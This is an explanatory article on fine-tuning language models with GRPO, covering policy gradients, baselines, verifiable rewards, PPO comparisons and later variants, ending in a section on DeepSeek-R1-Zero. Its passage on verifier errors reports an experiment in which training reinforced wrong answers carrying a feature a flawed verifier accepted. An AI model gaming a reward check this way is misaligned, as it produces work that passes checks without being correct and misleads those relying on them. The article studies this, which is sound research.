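# Fine-tuning language models with GRPO: what data it needs and why verifiable rewards matter

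## Learning from examples and learning from scores

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an algorithm for fine-tuning large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at a particular task. The most familiar method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which uses scores instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training then makes the better-scored answers more likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in early 2024, and it has since become a standard way to train models to reason in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an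 answer is right.

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see on a single question: "What is 17 × 24?"

### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because of these random draws, the same question can lead to a different answer each time.

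Reinforcement-learning researchers call a model seen in this way a policy. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, that probability is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

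Each factor is the probability of drawing one token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. SFT and reinforcement learning both train a model by raising or lowering the log-probability of an answer, but they differ in who wrote the answer and by how much they raise or lower it.

### Imitating a worked solution

For SFT, somebody has to write the answer out first, either a person or a stronger model. Such a written-out answer is a demonstration. For the example it might read "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 × 24 = 408." Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the demonstration's $t$-th token when the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration stand before it. The SFT loss, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) defines it, is the log-probability of the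 whole demonstration with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T\big)$$

Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training mostly raises the probability of tokens that the model would probably not have written. Pretraining, when a model first learns from enormous amounts of text, uses the same formula. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one difference is that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

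The loss does not depend on whether 408 is correct. It treats the word "so" as a token like any other, and a demonstration that ended in 418 would train the model towards 418 in the same way. The loss also pushes the model towards the demonstrated method. A model that would have computed 17 × 25 − 17, which is equally correct, learns to split 24 into 20 and 4 instead.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

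Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity: the average score of the answers that the model itself writes. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward, meaning the number that an answer earns, the average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

To raise $J$, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ grows fastest. The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to list, but a short piece of calculus gets around that. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

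$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The last expression is an average over answers that the model writes, so sampling can estimate it. Each training step samples a few answers from the model, scores them, and raises each one's log-probability in proportion to its score. This is the basic policy gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The reward is not differentiated, so any program can supply it.

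A person now supplies only the answer to 17 × 24, which is 408. Suppose the model makes two attempts. In the first, it adds 340 and 68 and gets 408. In the second, it miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and gets 398. A program compares each final number with 408 and gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The update then makes the whole first attempt more likely, including its working, although no person wrote or checked that working.

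Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. This is why learning from scores can work for text, where blind trial and error would almost never find a good answer among the astronomical number of possibilities. In their experiments, a basic policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that credits each token with the rewards from that point on, beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the more elaborate algorithm that was then standard, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Their rewards came from a model of human preferences, so the result may not carry over to checkable mathematics. The argument that learning depends on the model's starting point does carry over, and it implies that a model that never produces the answer 408 has no success to reinforce.

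### Why subtract a baseline

The raw update is noisy. If wrong answers scored 10 and right ones 11, it would push both kinds up almost equally, and the difference would show only over a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. Under that condition it leaves the average gradient alone, and the proof, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, an online introduction to policy optimisation, also sets out, takes one line:

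$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together.

A toy example shows how a baseline can reduce noise. A model can answer only 408 or 398, each half the time, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of 408. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for 408 and −0.5 for 398. Without a baseline, drawing 408, the correct answer, moves the parameter by 0.5 and drawing 398 moves it by 0, which averages 0.25. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, a correct draw moves it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one by −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average is the same and the noise is gone. This result depends on the even split. If the model were right 75% of the time, subtracting the average reward would make the updates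 noisier than using no baseline. Subtracting the average reward does help in real training, but this is an empirical finding, and OpenAI presents it as one.

The advantage is the score minus the baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline, while GRPO uses the average score of the group of answers to the same prompt. That average includes the answer's own score, which strictly breaks the rule, but the effect is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, with $K$ answers, subtracting the group's average gives exactly $(K-1)/K$ times the advantage from averaging only the other answers, which obeys the rule. With 16 answers, the step is on average about 6% shorter and points in the same direction.

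### On-policy data

The policy gradient averages over answers from the current model. These answers are on-policy data, while text from a human, another model or a much older version of the same model is off-policy. The prompts in a reinforcement-learning dataset can therefore be reused, but the model has to write new answers once its parameters change. OpenAI warns that after the first step on a batch, the loss is no longer connected to performance and can keep falling while the policy gets much worse. GRPO can still take several steps per batch, with a correction for how the model has changed since it wrote the answers.

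SFT and reinforcement learning are more closely related than they seem. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as an off-policy policy gradient in which every demonstration has an advantage of 1. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* splits the GRPO loss, with some refinements removed, into two parts. The first raises the log-probability of correct attempts and is the SFT loss with the model's own successes in place of the demonstrations. The second lowers the log-probability of failed attempts and has no counterpart in SFT.

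### Three things called "labels"

Whether GRPO works without labelled answers, as people often say, depends on which of three meanings of "label" they are using.

| Label | For "What is 17 × 24?" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A worked solution ending in 408 | SFT |
| Reference answer or test | The number 408 | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
| Preference | "Answer A is better than answer B" | Training a reward model |

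Reinforcement learning for chatbots first used human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a second neural network, to give the chosen answer the higher score. The usual formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Developers then train the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model. This method suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check directly, but the reward is only a learned estimate of what people prefer.

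*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, giving 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As the report acknowledges, others had already trained models on matched answers and on the results of running code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results worse. The training algorithm was PPO rather than GRPO, which is possible because RLVR specifies only the source of the reward and not how the model is updated from it.

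The Tülu 3 prompts also show what "without labelled answers" means in practice. About half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems, each with a known final answer. The rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, and these needed no answer key, only a checking function for each type of constraint. None of this training used demonstrations, so GRPO does not need them, but the verifiers people usually pair with it still need a reference answer or tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a growing set of exceptions, such as rewards from the model's own majority vote or from a judge with a scoring guide.

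Reference answers can come from models instead of people. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* used commercial models to write physics problems with solutions and test inputs, and kept only the synthetic problems for which GPT-5 could reach the same result. The whole collection, including the evaluation sets, cost about $2,500.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is the program that decides whether an answer is correct. It can produce false positives, by accepting wrong answers, and false negatives, by rejecting correct ones.

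Both kinds of error occur in ordinary software. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used verifiers on correct mathematical answers that had been rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one verifier, in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so a correct answer could go unrewarded because of a full stop. Another verifier allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the true value was 10,000 or more. Xin generated the rewrites mechanically, so the percentages do not measure how often a model in training would lose a reward.

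*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) finds that rule-based verifiers tend to reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, while language models used as verifiers are easier to fool into accepting wrong ones. Whether a reward is wrong also depends on what it is supposed to measure. For example, an attempt at 17 × 24 that takes 17 × 20 to be 350 and 17 × 4 to be 58 still arrives at the correct answer, 408, because the two mistakes cancel. A reward of 1 is right for the final answer but is a false positive if the reward is meant to check the reasoning.

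The baseline helps explain how much harm random errors do. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1 - \rho^-$. The baseline removes whatever the two have in common, and the gap that remains is

$$J_{\text{verifier}} = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, 70% of the signal remains, so learning is slower but still favours correct answers. If the two error rates add up to 100%, no signal remains, and if they exceed 100%, training favours wrong answers.

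That calculation assumes the verifier's errors are random. If the verifier instead accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, and the model can produce that feature, the policy gradient will reinforce it just as it reinforces correct answers. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a clean verifier.

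### Counting successes: pass@k

Because a model's answers vary from draw to draw, researchers report more than one kind of accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model gets a question right with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its questions. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely here. One that is right 20% of the time on every question has a pass@5 of 67%; one that is always right on a fifth of the questions and hopeless on the rest has a pass@5 of 20%.

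The same formula gives the chance that a group of attempts contains a correct answer to reinforce. If the model solves a question once in a hundred tries, pass@8 is about 8%, so more than nine in ten groups of eight will contain no correct answer.

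## DeepSeekMath: how GRPO works

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) as the last stage of building a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They took a model trained mostly on program code, pretrained it further on a mix that included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, fine-tuned it on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. They used GRPO partly to save memory, because the standard algorithm, PPO, would have required training a second network about as large as the model itself.

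### PPO and its value network

PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, gets its baseline from a value network. At each token, this network uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict the reward that the finished answer will earn. In the failed attempt at 17 × 24, for example, the model wrote 58 for 17 × 4. A good value network might predict a reward of 0.8 just before the 58 and 0.1 just after it, and PPO could then lower the probability of that token in particular.

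Such a network takes a lot of memory and compute. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* counts four models in PPO: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the original policy, and the value network, which is also a large language model and has to be trained during the same run. The value network is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only with the last token, and the network has to learn what to predict at every position from that single number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's later reasoning model, adds that a model reasoning at length often goes back and corrects itself, so the beginning of a long answer is a poor guide to its final reward.

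GRPO drops the value network and uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so every question needs a whole group of answers.

### From eight rollouts to eight advantages

A training step begins with sampling. The software keeps a copy of the current policy, called the old policy, and uses it to write a group of $G$ rollouts for each question in the batch. Each rollout then receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

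$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that two of eight rollouts are correct, and that a correct rollout earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other results give other values:

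| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalizes a rare failure. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

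### One advantage for every token

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a correct rollout, the sound arithmetic gets +1.73, but so do any filler and any false start that the model later corrected. In a wrong rollout, the good steps before the mistake get −0.58, the same as the mistake itself.

GRPO credits a step only according to how often it occurs in right and wrong answers. Suppose all eight rollouts, two right and six wrong, start by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. Ignoring differences in length, the advantages for that step add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. If the mistake "17 × 4 = 58" occurs in three wrong answers and no right ones, its total is −1.73. If the model checks its result in both right answers and one wrong one, the total for checking is +2.89.

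Using the reward of the whole answer in place of a separate advantage for each token is cruder than using a good value network. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains that it leaves the expected gradient of PPO's objective unchanged, as long as there is no clipping. It does make the gradient estimate noisier. A single group can easily reinforce a bad step in an answer that happened to score well, and such errors average out only over many groups.

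### The clipped ratio

GRPO takes its correction for out-of-date rollouts from PPO. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and let $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ be the probability that the old policy gave it. The correction is the ratio of the two:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

The objective multiplies each token's advantage by this ratio, so a token that is 1.1 times as likely under the current policy as under the old one counts 1.1 times as much.

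To keep the policy from running too far on old data, PPO and GRPO limit the ratio to a range around 1, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Each token contributes

$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 in this example. If the advantage is positive and the token has already become more than 1.2 times as likely, the expression is flat, its gradient is zero, and the token gets no further push. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio has fallen below 0.8. Because of the minimum, the limit applies only in those two cases. A token that has moved the wrong way, such as a token from a failed rollout that has become more likely, keeps its full gradient.

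### Staying close to a reference model

The last part of the objective is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current policy's, the penalty for that token is

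$$d_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t} - \log \rho_{i,t} - 1$$

This penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved. Averaged over tokens sampled from the current policy, it equals the KL divergence exactly. The average of $-\log \rho$ is the divergence by definition. The average of $\rho$ is $\sum \pi_\theta \times \pi_{\text{ref}} / \pi_\theta = 1$, so the remaining part, $\rho - 1$, adds nothing on average and only keeps each estimate from going negative.

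PPO implementations usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token. Shao and colleagues moved the penalty into the objective, which keeps the advantages as simple as in the example above. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a penalty inside the reward accumulates over the answer, so it may unintentionally discourage long answers.

### The full objective

Put together, GRPO averages the clipped terms, less the drift penalty, over the tokens of each rollout. That gives the rollout a value $L_i$, and training maximises the average of $L_i$ over rollouts and questions:

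$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\big(c_{i,t} - \beta\, d_{i,t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_G}{G}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The parameters of the policy in training |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | Average over questions $x$ from the training set and groups of rollouts from the old policy |
| $G$ | Number of rollouts in a group |
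| $y_i$, $\lvert y_i \rvert$ | Rollout $i$ and its length in tokens |
| $c_{i,t}$ | Clipped term for token $t$, computed from $w_{i,t}$, $\hat{A}_i$ and $\varepsilon$ as above |
| $w_{i,t}$ | Probability of token $t$ now, divided by its probability under the old policy |
| $\hat{A}_i$ | Advantage of rollout $i$, the same for all its tokens |
| $\varepsilon$ | How far the ratio may move from 1 before clipping |
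| $d_{i,t}$ | Estimated drift from the reference model at token $t$ |
| $\beta$ | Weight of the drift penalty |

The original run used less of this than the formula suggests. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the current and old policies were identical when the software computed the gradient. Every ratio was then 1 and the clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL penalty, the update came down to

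$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

GRPO is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. It also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and each answer's loss by the answer's length, and these divisions later turned out to matter.

### The 2024 experiment

The run started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already gone through SFT. GRPO trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a grade-school benchmark, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The questions came from the SFT data, so demonstrations existed, but GRPO used only the questions. The model generated 64 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens for each question, and $\beta$ was 0.04.

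Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The MATH score was close to GPT-4's 52.9% at the time. Scores also rose on two Chinese benchmarks, from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH and from 73.2% to 79.6% on MGSM-zh, although the questions used for reinforcement learning were in English. MGSM-zh consists of GSM8K problems in Chinese, so that gain mostly shows that the improvement carried over to another language.

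In this run, each rollout was scored by a learned reward model, which the team trained from their 7-billion-parameter base model. GRPO needs a score for every rollout, but it doesn't require a verifier, because the score can come from a neural network, a program or a person. Shao and colleagues argued that comparing answers within a group suits reward models well, because those models usually learn from such comparisons. The rewards still depended indirectly on correctness checks, because the reward model learned from rule-based judgments of whether answers were right. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it dropped the learned model and rewarded answers by rule.

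The paper tests GRPO against a simpler method, but not against PPO. The simpler method samples answers from the current model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them as if they were demonstrations. GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the experiment can't show which of two differences helped. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, which the simpler method ignores, and it used the reward model's graded scores, whereas the simpler method treated all correct answers alike.

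Shao and colleagues also tried GRPO with process supervision, in which a reward model scores every step of the reasoning. GRPO then normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. If a rollout's three steps have normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The last step, where the answer went wrong, gets the largest penalty. This version performed better than ordinary GRPO in the 1.3-billion-parameter experiments, but it needs a reward model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

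### How much the value network was worth

DeepSeek later published a comparison of GRPO with PPO in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. It used both algorithms to train a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token, on the MATH task. At its usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning.

The setting that made the difference is called $\lambda$. PPO usually computes a token's advantage from the changes in the value network's predictions after that point. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the formula is

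$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \geq 0} \lambda^k \,(V_{t+k+1} - V_{t+k})$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and the actual reward takes the place of the prediction after the last token. If $\lambda$ is 1, everything in between cancels and the advantage is the final reward minus $V_t$. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, then for a token 100 places before the end the actual reward enters with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. The rest depends on the predictions of a network that is hard to train. That probably explains why PPO did badly at 0.95 and nearly caught up at 1.0, where it differs from GRPO mainly in its baseline.

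GRPO's inventors made this comparison with one model on one task. They argue that GRPO takes fewer resources than PPO because it has no second network to hold in memory and no $\lambda$ to search for. They don't claim that it learns better than a well-tuned PPO.

### The two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that both of GRPO's extra divisions distort training.

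Dividing by length spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token's share is −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one, so the long answer is penalised less per token. Among correct answers, short ones are rewarded more per token. Together, these effects tend to make wrong answers longer.

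This matters because many researchers had taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Without the two divisions, answers grew while the reward rose, then levelled off. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks became much shorter, and accuracy held up. The formula was therefore responsible for part of the growth under GRPO, and learning for the rest. Five popular open-source PPO implementations also divided by answer length, although PPO's published objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, does not.

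*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also links the length division to instability. It finds that GRPO training was unstable on a base model whose answers to the same question varied greatly in length, but stable on a model whose answers varied less.

The other division, by the standard deviation, changes how much each question counts. Suppose the model solves a question with probability $p$, and the group is large. Subtracting the mean leaves an average update of $\nabla p$, which is exactly the direction that improves accuracy. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's average update is

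$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the update at $p = 0.5$ and multiplies it by about ten at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. Questions that are very hard or nearly solved therefore get about five times the weight of questions of medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, and it is one if the goal is average accuracy. Someone who cares most about hard questions might want the extra weight on those, but probably not on questions the model already gets right 99% of the time.

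Their fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. In the example with eight rollouts, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Han and Hu note that Dr. GRPO is practically equivalent to REINFORCE leave-one-out, a 2019 method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers.

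Liu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on that, so they saw no need to keep a reference model in memory.

### Variants of the update

Most changes to GRPO since 2025 have concerned the ratio and its clipping. These had no effect in the original run, but they become important when developers split a large batch into several updates to reduce sampling. The variants described here all keep the group's mean as the baseline, but some don't divide by the standard deviation.

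**Whole answers in place of tokens.** Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team used to train its Qwen3 models. It keeps GRPO's advantage, standard deviation included, but replaces the token ratios with one ratio per answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Clipping then removes or keeps an entire answer. The root is necessary because small changes in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. The permitted range is therefore narrow. In the team's experiment, $s_i$ could rise only 0.0004 above 1 before clipping, at which point a 1,000-token answer has become about 1.5 times as likely.

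The team developed GSPO because training was unstable in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks. After a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind, about 10% of the sub-networks that handled a given rollout had changed, which made token probabilities fluctuate. GRPO trained properly only if the software made the new model send tokens through the same sub-networks as the old one. GSPO didn't need this workaround, and it improved the model more with the same amount of computation.

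Zheng and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's objective, which they call "ill-posed". They argue that reweighting works as an average over many samples, while GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. This claim seems too strong. Han and Hu show that token ratios, before clipping, give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a well-defined approximate objective, which PPO also uses. GSPO's own ratio isn't an exact correction either, because it takes a root. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the reweighting from GSPO but kept the clipping. On the same 30-billion-parameter model, the learning curves with and without reweighting mostly overlapped. That is one model on one dataset, but it suggests that GSPO's advantage comes from which answers it discards, not from how it weights the rest.

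**Clipping the weight and keeping the token.** The Chinese company MiniMax found a different fault. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that clipping discarded words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which a model uses to question its own reasoning. These words are rare at first, and rare tokens reach the clipping limit quickly. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 1.5% has a ratio of 1.5 and is clipped, while a token at 90% can never exceed a ratio of 1.11. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so a token clipped after the first round had no influence on the other 15.

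MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the ratio but treats it as a fixed weight on the gradient:

$$\min(w_{i,t},\, 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}}) \times \hat{A}_i \times \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

In CISPO, a token beyond the limit still contributes to the update with a capped weight, whereas in GRPO it would contribute nothing. This uses every token but makes the average update slightly wrong. CISPO has no KL penalty, and it divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short answers count equally. Trained on mathematics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, it matched DAPO, a strong GRPO variant from earlier in 2025, in half the training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later generation of models that still uses CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that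 CISPO reached the best eventual performance of the algorithms from the preceding year.

DeepSeek had dealt with the same problem more bluntly, by setting $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. A token could then become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect.

**Favouring less likely answers.** In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) observed that GRPO concentrates on correct answers the model already tends to write, because likely answers turn up more often in a group and so together get more weight. ReCo keeps GRPO's advantages but gives less weight to more probable rollouts and more weight to tokens where the model still has a real choice. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 was 3.1 and 3.6 points higher than with GRPO on two Qwen models and 11.3 points higher on a Llama model. However, the Llama model still averaged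 57.5% with ReCo, below its 59.7% before training.

Much of the work in late 2026 concerns a flaw in how developers run GRPO. They generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. The proof that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient depends on $\sum \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ being zero. If the rollouts come from a slightly different distribution $q$, the corresponding sum $\sum q \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ isn't zero, and a nonzero term remains even when every answer earns the same reward. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this term drift. When rewards are positive, drift pulls the model towards the generating program's version of it. The generating program then receives the new parameters,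 and the error builds up from step to step.

The group baseline only partly helps with this. In a small experiment that deliberately perturbed the generating model, training was most stable with group-centred rewards and least stable with plain rewards of 1 and 0. But the advantages in a group add up to zero only over whole answers. The expected advantage is positive partway through a promising answer and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at the points where there is something to learn. Score centering computes the unwanted average at each position and subtracts it. The formula needs no ratio, but the generating program has to record its probabilities for roughly the 128 most likely tokens. On models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters whose generating copy ran at reduced numerical precision, score centering matched or beat the ratio-based corrections, and the margin grew with the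 mismatch.

Han and Hu worked out when a developer needs score centering as well as subtracting the group's mean. Score centering adds nothing to mean subtraction when each answer has a single ratio. With clipped token ratios, the usual GRPO set-up, subtracting the mean alone generally leaves the gradient biased. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), a follow-up from November, also restores a KL penalty, but measures drift from the policy that generated the rollouts, not from the original model. By December, Lambert (2026) had listed industrial adopters of score centering in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, including StableReinforce, part of the training service Tinker.

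## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewards computed by rules

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Programs scored the model's answers, without any learned reward. The GRPO training started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, and included no worked solutions for the model to imitate.

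The base model had already seen many examples of reasoning in pretraining, though. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on R1-Zero and its successor, the pretraining text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers from OpenAI's models, which the team had not added deliberately. The team credits this exposure with the base model's ability to write plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones. The run therefore shows that GRPO can work without demonstrations when pretraining has already supplied a great deal of reasoning.

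### Two rules

R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, software ran the model's program on test cases. The format reward went to answers that enclosed their reasoning in a pair of tags, which separated the reasoning from the final answer. The prompt asked for this layout but gave no advice on how to solve the problem.

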